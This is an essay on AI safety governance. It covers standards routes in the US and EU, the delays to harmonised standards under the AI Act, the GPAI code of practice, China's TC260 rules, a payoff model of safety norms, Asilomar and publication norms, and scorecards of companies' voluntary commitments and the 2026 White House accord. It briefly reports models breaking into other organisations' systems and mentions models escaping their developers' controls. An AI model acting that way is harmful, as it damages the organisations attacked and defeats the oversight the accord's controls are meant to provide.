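Safety in AI research resembles the pollution case, but it is even harder for customers to reward, because someone who pays for a chatbot cannot see how carefully the company guarded the model during training. Cihon therefore thought a standard for safe research was unlikely to appear unless the AI community deliberately tried to create one.

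### Practice first or law first

In the United States, standards usually come before the law. In 2022 the AI governance researchers O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung described the route in four steps:

1. Safety specialists in an industry try out precautions and come to agree informally on the best ones.
2. A private standards body turns some of these into standards, under rules that let the affected groups take part and appeal.
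3. If the government decides to regulate, the law refers to the standard instead of listing the technical requirements itself.
4. International bodies such as ISO reconcile the standards of different countries, so an American standard can end up applying abroad.

A private association of fire-safety specialists, for example, revises the National Electrical Code every three years, and most states make it law. Since the mid-1990s, federal law has required agencies to prefer private standards over their own, though they can still write standards when they need to.

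O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that this arrangement spares legislators the engineering detail and makes the rules easier to amend. They also see two other advantages. A precisely written precaution is cheaper for a new company to copy, and American competition law gives some protection to companies that meet to write standards, so rival AI developers can discuss safety at those meetings with less fear of prosecutors accusing them of collusion.

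In Europe the law usually comes before the standard. Since 1985 EU legislators have written general "essential requirements" into product laws and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies to write these standards: CEN, CENELEC (electrical technology) and ETSI (telecommunications). A committee writes a draft and opens it to public comment (the "enquiry"), and national standards institutes then vote on the final text. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law (the "presumption of conformity"). A company can still choose another method, as an aircraft maker can with DO-178C.

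Both routes have trouble when nobody yet knows how to make the technology safe. On the American route, specialists have nothing to agree on, so the process stalls at the first step and the government may never regulate. On the European route, companies have a legal duty and a deadline, but no agreed way to comply.

### Can standards influence the leading developers?

Cihon, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, argued in 2019 that international standards could help rival developers and countries trust each other. They can settle technical disagreements in a standards committee, where consensus doesn't require everyone to agree. A modest agreement can also lead to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than cooperating on ozone research, but it provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were destroying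 the ozone layer.

Standards could also let a company tell its rivals which precautions it takes without publishing training methods they could copy. For example, committing to a standard for protecting its models from theft would reveal very little about the models themselves. But rivals have no reason to believe the commitment unless an auditor accepted by both sides checks it. The leading companies would also have to take part, and Cihon noted that they were conspicuously absent from AI standards work at the time.

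Cihon later became more cautious. A comment under O'Keefe and colleagues' essay warns that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". The forum now displays the comment as anonymous, but it is evidently Cihon's because it refers to "my initial report". Standards normally spread practices from the leading companies to the rest of the industry. This raises the industry's minimum level of safety, but the most capable and possibly most dangerous models come from the companies that are already ahead.

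Cihon thought the problem could be overcome. He suggested that a separate standards body for AI safety might make sense, and that experts could be surveyed regularly on which safety practices were mature enough to standardise. He also advised AI companies to employ people whose full-time job is to follow standards work, so that it takes less of their researchers' time.

The caution weakens the 2019 argument but doesn't refute it. Two leading developers could build some trust by standardising a precaution that both already take, such as keeping records of accidents. Getting either to adopt a new and expensive one would probably take a law or an important customer. Slow standards may come too late even for the followers. If the followers are a year behind the leaders, and the standard takes three years from the day the leaders reach a dangerous capability, the followers will have had that capability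 for two years before the standard is ready.

Standardising a method too early can also do harm. If a committee adopts a weak test for dangerous capabilities and the law presumes that any company passing it has complied, the company has a legal defence and less reason to look for problems the test misses. ISO and the IEC typically revise their standards every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, but a capability test can go out of date within a year.

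In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, tried to identify which topics were ready for standards. It judged that terminology, shared testing practices, the labelling of digital content, documentation of data and plans for responding to incidents were ready, but that methods for explaining a model's internal reasoning needed more research first. Including testing was bold, because Reuel and colleagues had found it immature that year, but a committee can agree on how to report a test before it knows which test is best. As a further safeguard, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to search for safety problems in good faith and forbidding them to conclude that a system is safe merely because they have completed a checklist.

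### How Europe missed its deadline

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. On 22 May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The deadline was April 2025, which would have given companies more than a year to prepare before their duties began on 2 August 2026.

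In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the officials had found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The April deadline passed without a finished standard. The Commission then issued a new request to match the final text of the Act, with a deadline of August 2026, the same month companies would have to start complying.

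By October 2025 the committee was clearly going to miss that deadline too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures the two bodies adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them only for information and final comments. If the national institutes approved a draft at the enquiry stage, it could skip the formal vote. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

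The new target was the end of 2026, several months after the duties were supposed to begin, so meeting it would still have left a gap. The European Parliament and Council closed the gap with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, which moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old date. The regulation cites late standards and guidance, but also member states' delay in setting up enforcement authorities, so faster committees alone might not have saved the original date.

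The first standard, EN 18286, appeared the same month. It explains how companies that supply AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, which covers matters such as design checks, testing and record-keeping. According to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. It went through the normal formal vote, so the October 2025 shortcut can't explain its arrival.

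The rest were less advanced. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their status on 10 July:

| Subject of the draft standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy | In public consultation until 16 July |
| Cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Risk management | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | In public consultation until 20 August |
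| Computer vision | Consultation finished; committee working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

A draft that entered consultation in September is unlikely to have legal effect before 2027, because the Commission still has to assess the final version. So in December 2026, a company could use a harmonised standard to show that it managed quality properly, but probably not yet to show that it managed bias in its data.

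### The lead time

Counting from the Commission's first request gives these times:

| Event | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline for the standards | April 2025 | 23 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard | July 2026 | 38 |
| The first standard takes legal effect | October 2026 | 41 |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 54 |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems in products | August 2028 | 62 |

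The standard was first used 41 months (nearly three and a half years) after the request and 64 months after the committee was founded. Companies can follow it voluntarily, but no stand-alone system has to meet the high-risk requirements until four and a half years after the request.

For this kind of work, 41 months is fairly quick. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average. That average may be measured from a different starting point, but the original deadline of 23 months still looks very optimistic. The committee was late partly because the Commission had asked for an entire set of standards in about a third of the time a single standard normally takes.

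AI became much more capable during those 41 months. METR estimated that GPT-4, the leading public model when the Commission made its request, had a time horizon of about five minutes. In November 2026, a month after the first standard took effect, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. EN 18286 is still useful, because a quality management system helps whatever the model can do. But a standard that had fixed a particular capability test in 2023 would probably have been useless by the time anyone could apply it.

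### Why the work was slow

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the limited resources of the standards bodies, a tight timetable and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large committee. More staff would help with some of this, but wouldn't do much to speed up the sequence of drafting, comment, revision, voting and legal review, which is an example of what Ord calls serial depth.

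The committee also couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk and overall aims differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a lender may meet its own objectives even if its software wrongly turns down poor applicants.

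This part of the work had few precedents. Engineers can write a standard for the strength of a ladder and test it by loading a ladder until it breaks. But how much bias to accept in a recruitment system is partly a moral and legal question, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to answer it. The Commission's checklist still calls for reproducible tests and for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices.

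The order of events made things worse. The committee began work before the Act was final, so part of what it wrote was a guess about the law, and it had to adjust when the legal text changed and the Commission replaced its request. Starting early still saved some time, since the members had two years to organise themselves before the first request arrived.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut the average time for all European standards from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, it wants to set clearer deadlines, make more use of documents from other organisations, and let companies rely on unfinished results in some cases. It also wants to clarify when it may write "common specifications" itself to replace a missing standard. The AI Act already allowed this, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. Even four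 years would be longer than EN 18286 took, and much longer than the 11 months in which capability would rise eightfold on METR's current trend.

### Who sits on the committee

Critics of this system worry that regulated companies will write their own rules. Industry employees fill many seats on standards committees, partly because their employers can afford to send them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

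The European Commission answered that, in a survey of JTC 21, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it admitted that it had no official statistics, and the committee's internal website shows which national institute appointed each expert, not who employs them. Some of the "independents" may be consultants with corporate clients, and the campaigners want them to name those clients. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a company that pays someone to attend every meeting will probably achieve more than a charity whose volunteer attends a few.

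The EU pays some groups to take part. It gives the European consumer association for standards an average of about €1.4 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover all their standards work, not just their work on AI.

The Commission also defended the companies' role, arguing that they understand the technology and are the main users of the standards. The campaigners wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under those rules, anyone employed by a company that sells AI systems would have to leave. This would make the committee more independent, but it would lose many of the people who know whether a requirement can work.

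Disclosing who the members work for would cost less, but the committee's current code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's identity or employer. Drafts are also confidential, except during the public enquiry. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

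### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU used a faster process. The AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part through meetings and written comments on three drafts. The first meeting was on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

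That was ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. The process took nine months from the first meeting, or a little over eleven from the invitation.

| | EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | Transparency, copyright, safety and security of general-purpose models |
| Who settled the text | Committee experts, then a vote of national standards institutes | The 13 appointed experts, after comments from participants |
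| Time taken | 41 months from request to legal effect | About 11 months from invitation to publication |
| Legal effect | Companies that follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity | Companies can use it to show compliance, without that presumption |

Much of the time saved came from giving a few experts the final say. They had to read the objections, but they didn't have to win a vote. It also helped that the code covered few companies, several of which already had safety frameworks the experts could build on. The safety chapter calls on each developer to write such a framework, decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, test its models against them and report serious incidents.

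The trade-off was a weaker code. Regulation 2026/1744 describes the legal effect of codes as limited and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to give a code general validity across the EU by formally approving it. Developers can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show by other means that they comply with the law. Those that sign still have considerable discretion because the code lets them set many of their own thresholds.

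Some of the text is also unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) studies a single commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for serious risks. The code divides this responsibility into overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The study found that this division most needed clarification, so it interprets the wording as a lawyer would interpret a statute and adds a detailed checklist. It came out in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began. A standards committee might have settled such questions before the code was published, but developers would then have had no common document in 2025.

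For a technology that changes this quickly, the code seems the better model for a first version. Its drafters could correct a mistake without repeating a three-year procedure, and a standards committee could later turn the parts that work into a harmonised standard with firmer legal status. If no harmonised standard follows, the code will stay in place permanently, though it was meant to be temporary.

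### The United States and China

American work on frontier AI has mostly produced voluntary guidance. NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and, in January 2025, a second draft of guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft advice on running automated tests of language models in January 2026, which is close to a measurement standard. In February the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents, mainly about security and whether agents from different companies can work together.

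In 2025 NIST also began producing "zero drafts" to shorten the early stage of standards work. It writes these preliminary texts using public comments, then hands them to a private standards body. The first topics included testing and the documentation of models and datasets. A committee that starts with a reasonable draft can skip months of argument about the outline, though its members still have to agree on the contents.

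O'Keefe's third step is largely missing, because the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI that could refer to the finished standards. California's SB 53 comes closest, requiring large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but it doesn't tell them which ones to follow. Under the White House accord, companies have promised minimum standards for their internal controls, but no standards body will have written them.

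China's government is more directly involved in setting standards. Its temporary rules for generative AI came into force in August 2023, and TC260, a government-run cybersecurity committee, published detailed safety requirements about six months later, in February 2024. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, and the model must decline at least 95% of those it is asked. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

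The committee could move quickly more easily because it didn't need rival companies to consent. The pass marks concern what a chatbot says, including political content the government forbids, so they give little information about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A separate TC260 framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and has no similar pass marks.

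Cihon hopes that standards could build trust between rivals, which would be hardest to achieve in an agreement between the United States and China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write frontier standards together. A group of like-minded governments could move fastest and might agree on safety thresholds, but it would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A worldwide committee would have the most legitimacy, but it would be the slowest and have the least expertise. A group including the United States and China would fall between the other two on speed and legitimacy, and would be best suited to basic precautions that each side wants the other to take.

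The paper's example is a plan for responding to AI incidents. Such a plan could specify whom to call when a model escapes its controls, and how soon, without the United States or China revealing how its models work. Both countries already belong to the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, so they could start without a new organisation. But the committee takes up only what its members propose, and according to the paper, it would probably be slow even if it were willing.

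## How do safety norms form, and do they hold?

A developer can adopt a safety precaution immediately, without waiting for a standards committee or a legislature. The precaution becomes a norm if competitors copy it and come to expect it of one another. Norms are therefore the quickest kind of governance to create, and AI companies have signed up to several sets of them since 2023. They are also the easiest to drop, because breaking them is usually legal.

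### How a norm takes hold

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks although no law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, companies at the Seoul summit promised to write frameworks too. Once one company had a framework, journalists and job applicants could ask the others where theirs was. Each company also risked less by limiting itself if its rivals accepted similar limits.

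For a norm to last, people have to notice when a company departs from it, and the departure has to cost the company something. Take two companies, A and B, that are each deciding whether to spend two months testing a new model before release. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to them:

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
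| **A skips the tests** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B both do better if both test than if neither does. But A gains a point by skipping the tests whatever B does. If B tests, A reaches the market first and gets 4 instead of 3. If B skips the tests, A gets 2 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so with nothing else at stake they both skip the tests and get 2 each.

Now suppose that outsiders discover skipped tests with probability *q*, and that exposure costs a company *c* points in lost customers, staff or goodwill. A company that skips the tests while its rival keeps testing can expect 4 − *qc*. Testing is stable when this is no better than the 3 it would get by testing:

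3 ≥ 4 − *qc*, which means *qc* ≥ 1

If the penalty for exposure is 2 points, outsiders have to catch at least half of the breaches for the norm to hold. If they catch only a quarter, the expected penalty is half a point, which leaves skipping the tests worth 3.5 points.

Skipping the tests can be stable too, if everyone does it. Nobody punishes a company for skipping them when testing isn't yet expected, and a company that tests alone gets 1 point instead of 2. The first company to test therefore needs another reward worth at least a point, such as customers who will pay for a safer product. Or its leaders may think testing is right and accept the loss.

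Rivals can also hold each other to a norm without public outcry, if each can see what the other is doing. Suppose A and B face the same choice with every new model, and each keeps testing until the other skips, then never tests again. Let *p* be the chance that the competition continues for another round. Always testing is worth 3 a round, or 3/(1 − *p*) in total. Skipping now is worth 4 this round and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Testing is at least as good when *p* is at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, testing is worth 30 and skipping is worth 22, but at *p* = 0.3, testing is worth 4.3 and skipping is worth 4.9.

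Norms that depend on reciprocity are likely to be weakest just before transformative AI arrives, because a company that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to care how its rivals will behave afterwards.

### Asilomar, 1975

The usual precedent for a safety norm among researchers comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but held off after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 he and ten others, including some inventors of the technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would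 have used DNA from animal viruses.

As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to a set of precautions. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and the participants agreed that a few experiments should not be done at all. Sixteen months later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

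The conditions for a stable norm were unusually good. Biologists build careers by publishing, so they had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, and publishing the results would have exposed them. The NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw its money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without the required approval, and he lost federal grants and a senior post as a result. Waiting also required little sacrifice, because the pause covered only some experiments and everyone knew that a conference would soon review it.

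AI developers differ from the biologists on nearly all of these points. They can make money from work they never publish, so outsiders may not learn of a breach. No single funder can punish them all. A company that delayed its work by several months could lose customers and investors, whereas the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974. And the biologists' norm became easier to keep as the evidence came in, while AI companies have had to consider stricter precautions as their models become more capable.

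AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. It produced 23 principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race. But the principles didn't identify any experiment to stop, and nobody could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored them.

### What to publish

AI developers first tried something like the biologists' restraint when deciding what to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because, it said, people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

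Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or of abandoning the openness that lets scientists check one another's work. The delay could also work only as long as nobody else built the same model. In August, two Brown University students released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Researchers' attitudes were more favourable to OpenAI than the argument suggested. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For work with some chance of causing harm, 59% supported a review before publication. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must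 always share the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods and withheld the model, which most respondents would apparently have allowed. But only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they may care more about AI governance than their colleagues do.

Over the next few years secrecy became normal at several leading companies, partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the model. When it withheld the size and training data of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. These mixed motives make the norm hard to enforce, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting the public or its profits. Meanwhile Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023, and several Chinese companies also made open release their usual practice.

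Computer security has a more settled norm. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed time, often 90 days. The vendor gets time to repair the program, but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem in December 2026. On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had made its discovery separately. They had told the US government first and were withholding both the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. No single vendor can fix such a weakness, because banks, browser makers and governments all have to change their systems.

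The case for withholding is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing at how people might misuse a model, whereas in 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use. But withholding is unlikely to work for long, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third may too. The decision mainly gives people time to replace the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

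Withholding a result is also different from stopping the research. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause their work on cryptography, but the companies' statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure and against slowing down, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

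### What experts agreed on in 2023

By 2023 researchers were looking for norms that covered much more than publication. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts to find out which norms already had support. They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May. About half worked at AI laboratories, and most of the others were academics or worked at think tanks and nonprofits. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

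A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and the average statement had the support of 85%. The differences between them are more informative:

| What the laboratory should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess a powerful model's risks before release | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models before release | 1.8 |
| Pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
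| Treat internal use of a model much like external release | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from other laboratories examine a model before release | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| Tell other laboratories before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

The two practices that would most help rivals check on each other both rank near the bottom in support. If a laboratory promises to test its models but won't let its competitors see anything, they have to trust that it keeps its promise. Practices covering internal use also got only moderate support, though by 2026 several evaluators thought that some of the worst risks arose there.

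Laboratory staff were slightly more favourable than the others overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics. They seemed less keen on pausing development (1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else) and on notifying governments before a release, but the differences on these statements were too small, in a sample of this size, to rule out chance.

The survey was good evidence about a fairly small group. Schuett and colleagues chose participants by reputation, and admitted that they had probably favoured people they knew. *New Survey*, a summary of the results, lists 33 participants, including Dafoe, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Ord and Whittlestone. The abstract wording also probably raised agreement. Respondents could easily agree that a laboratory should pause when it finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, because they did not have to decide which capabilities those are. Schuett and colleagues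 also did not ask respondents for their reasons, or what they would give up to follow a practice.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The first big test was the set of eight commitments that companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked about. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

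The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than most. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, and the other ten about 40%. This suggests that leading developers take such norms more seriously, but some of the others scored badly because the promises didn't fit them. For example, a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

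The companies did best where they had other reasons to act. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. They did worst at protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The study also can't show that the promise led a company to earn a point, since some companies might have taken the same steps without it. Some points were easy to get. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, and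 the White House set up no way to check compliance.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check. The number of signatories later grew from 16 to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. A company could have kept this promise with a few pages of text, so a failure rate of 40% is poor.

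The other twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores aren't comparable with the much higher ones for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done anything that would count towards a commitment, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether its written policy would meet the standards of a demanding industry.

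Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied whichever competitor did best on each criterion. At least one company had already accepted each of those commitments, so the others can't easily call them impossible. The gap was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes a breach almost impossible to prove.

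The study scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 even though its capability thresholds did not require it to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the latest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord followed several incidents in which companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

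The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch where the six agreed to it, but did not sign. Nobody can hold those two companies to this promise, but not signing doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, since both had scored above average on the 2023 commitments.

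Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
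4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Layers 2 and 4 deal with the weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues had found a year earlier, and the 2023 survey had included versions of all four. The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

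| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

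This is better designed than the 2023 commitments because it applies to fewer companies and sets dates, so by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. In the payoff table, the dates raise *q* for the promises that outsiders can observe.

They do much less for the rest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. The board meeting is only an aim. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could pay a firm to examine a few safeguards that the same firm had helped to design. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators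 work inside the company on considerably different terms, and either arrangement could plausibly count.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation. The task force used stronger language in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government can hurt a company that displeases it, for example by giving its contracts to another company. But whether it does so depends on the administration's mood, so companies can't know the consequences of a breach in advance.

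### Slowing down alone

Testing and auditing take some time, but a company can do both and still race. It would give up much more by following a norm of slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

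In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic would therefore give up about 17 days of training time for each day of postponement. Such a short postponement is plausible because other developers would carry on, and Anthropic's own staff could keep making discoveries that speed up the training run once it begins.

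The delay therefore has almost no direct benefit, though this estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the company fixes a security hole that would have let someone steal the model, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

The larger potential benefit is that other companies might follow. By going first, Anthropic risks the worst result in the payoff table, which goes to a company that keeps the norm alone. Its rivals could match the delay or use the six weeks to catch up. They would also need a way to know that Anthropic had waited, since a training run is much harder to observe from outside than a product launch. METR's staff in Anthropic's offices could probably confirm a delay if the company let them report on it. Amodei doesn't seem to be relying on rivals to follow voluntarily, because he has also outlined legislation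 that would bind them.

### Developers outside the norm

An agreement among a few companies leaves out other developers, and the most important of these are the ones that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a model can block a dangerous user or add a filter later. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

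Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If the three-month gap persists, a capability that Anthropic or OpenAI offers only with safeguards will be available to everyone without them about three months later.

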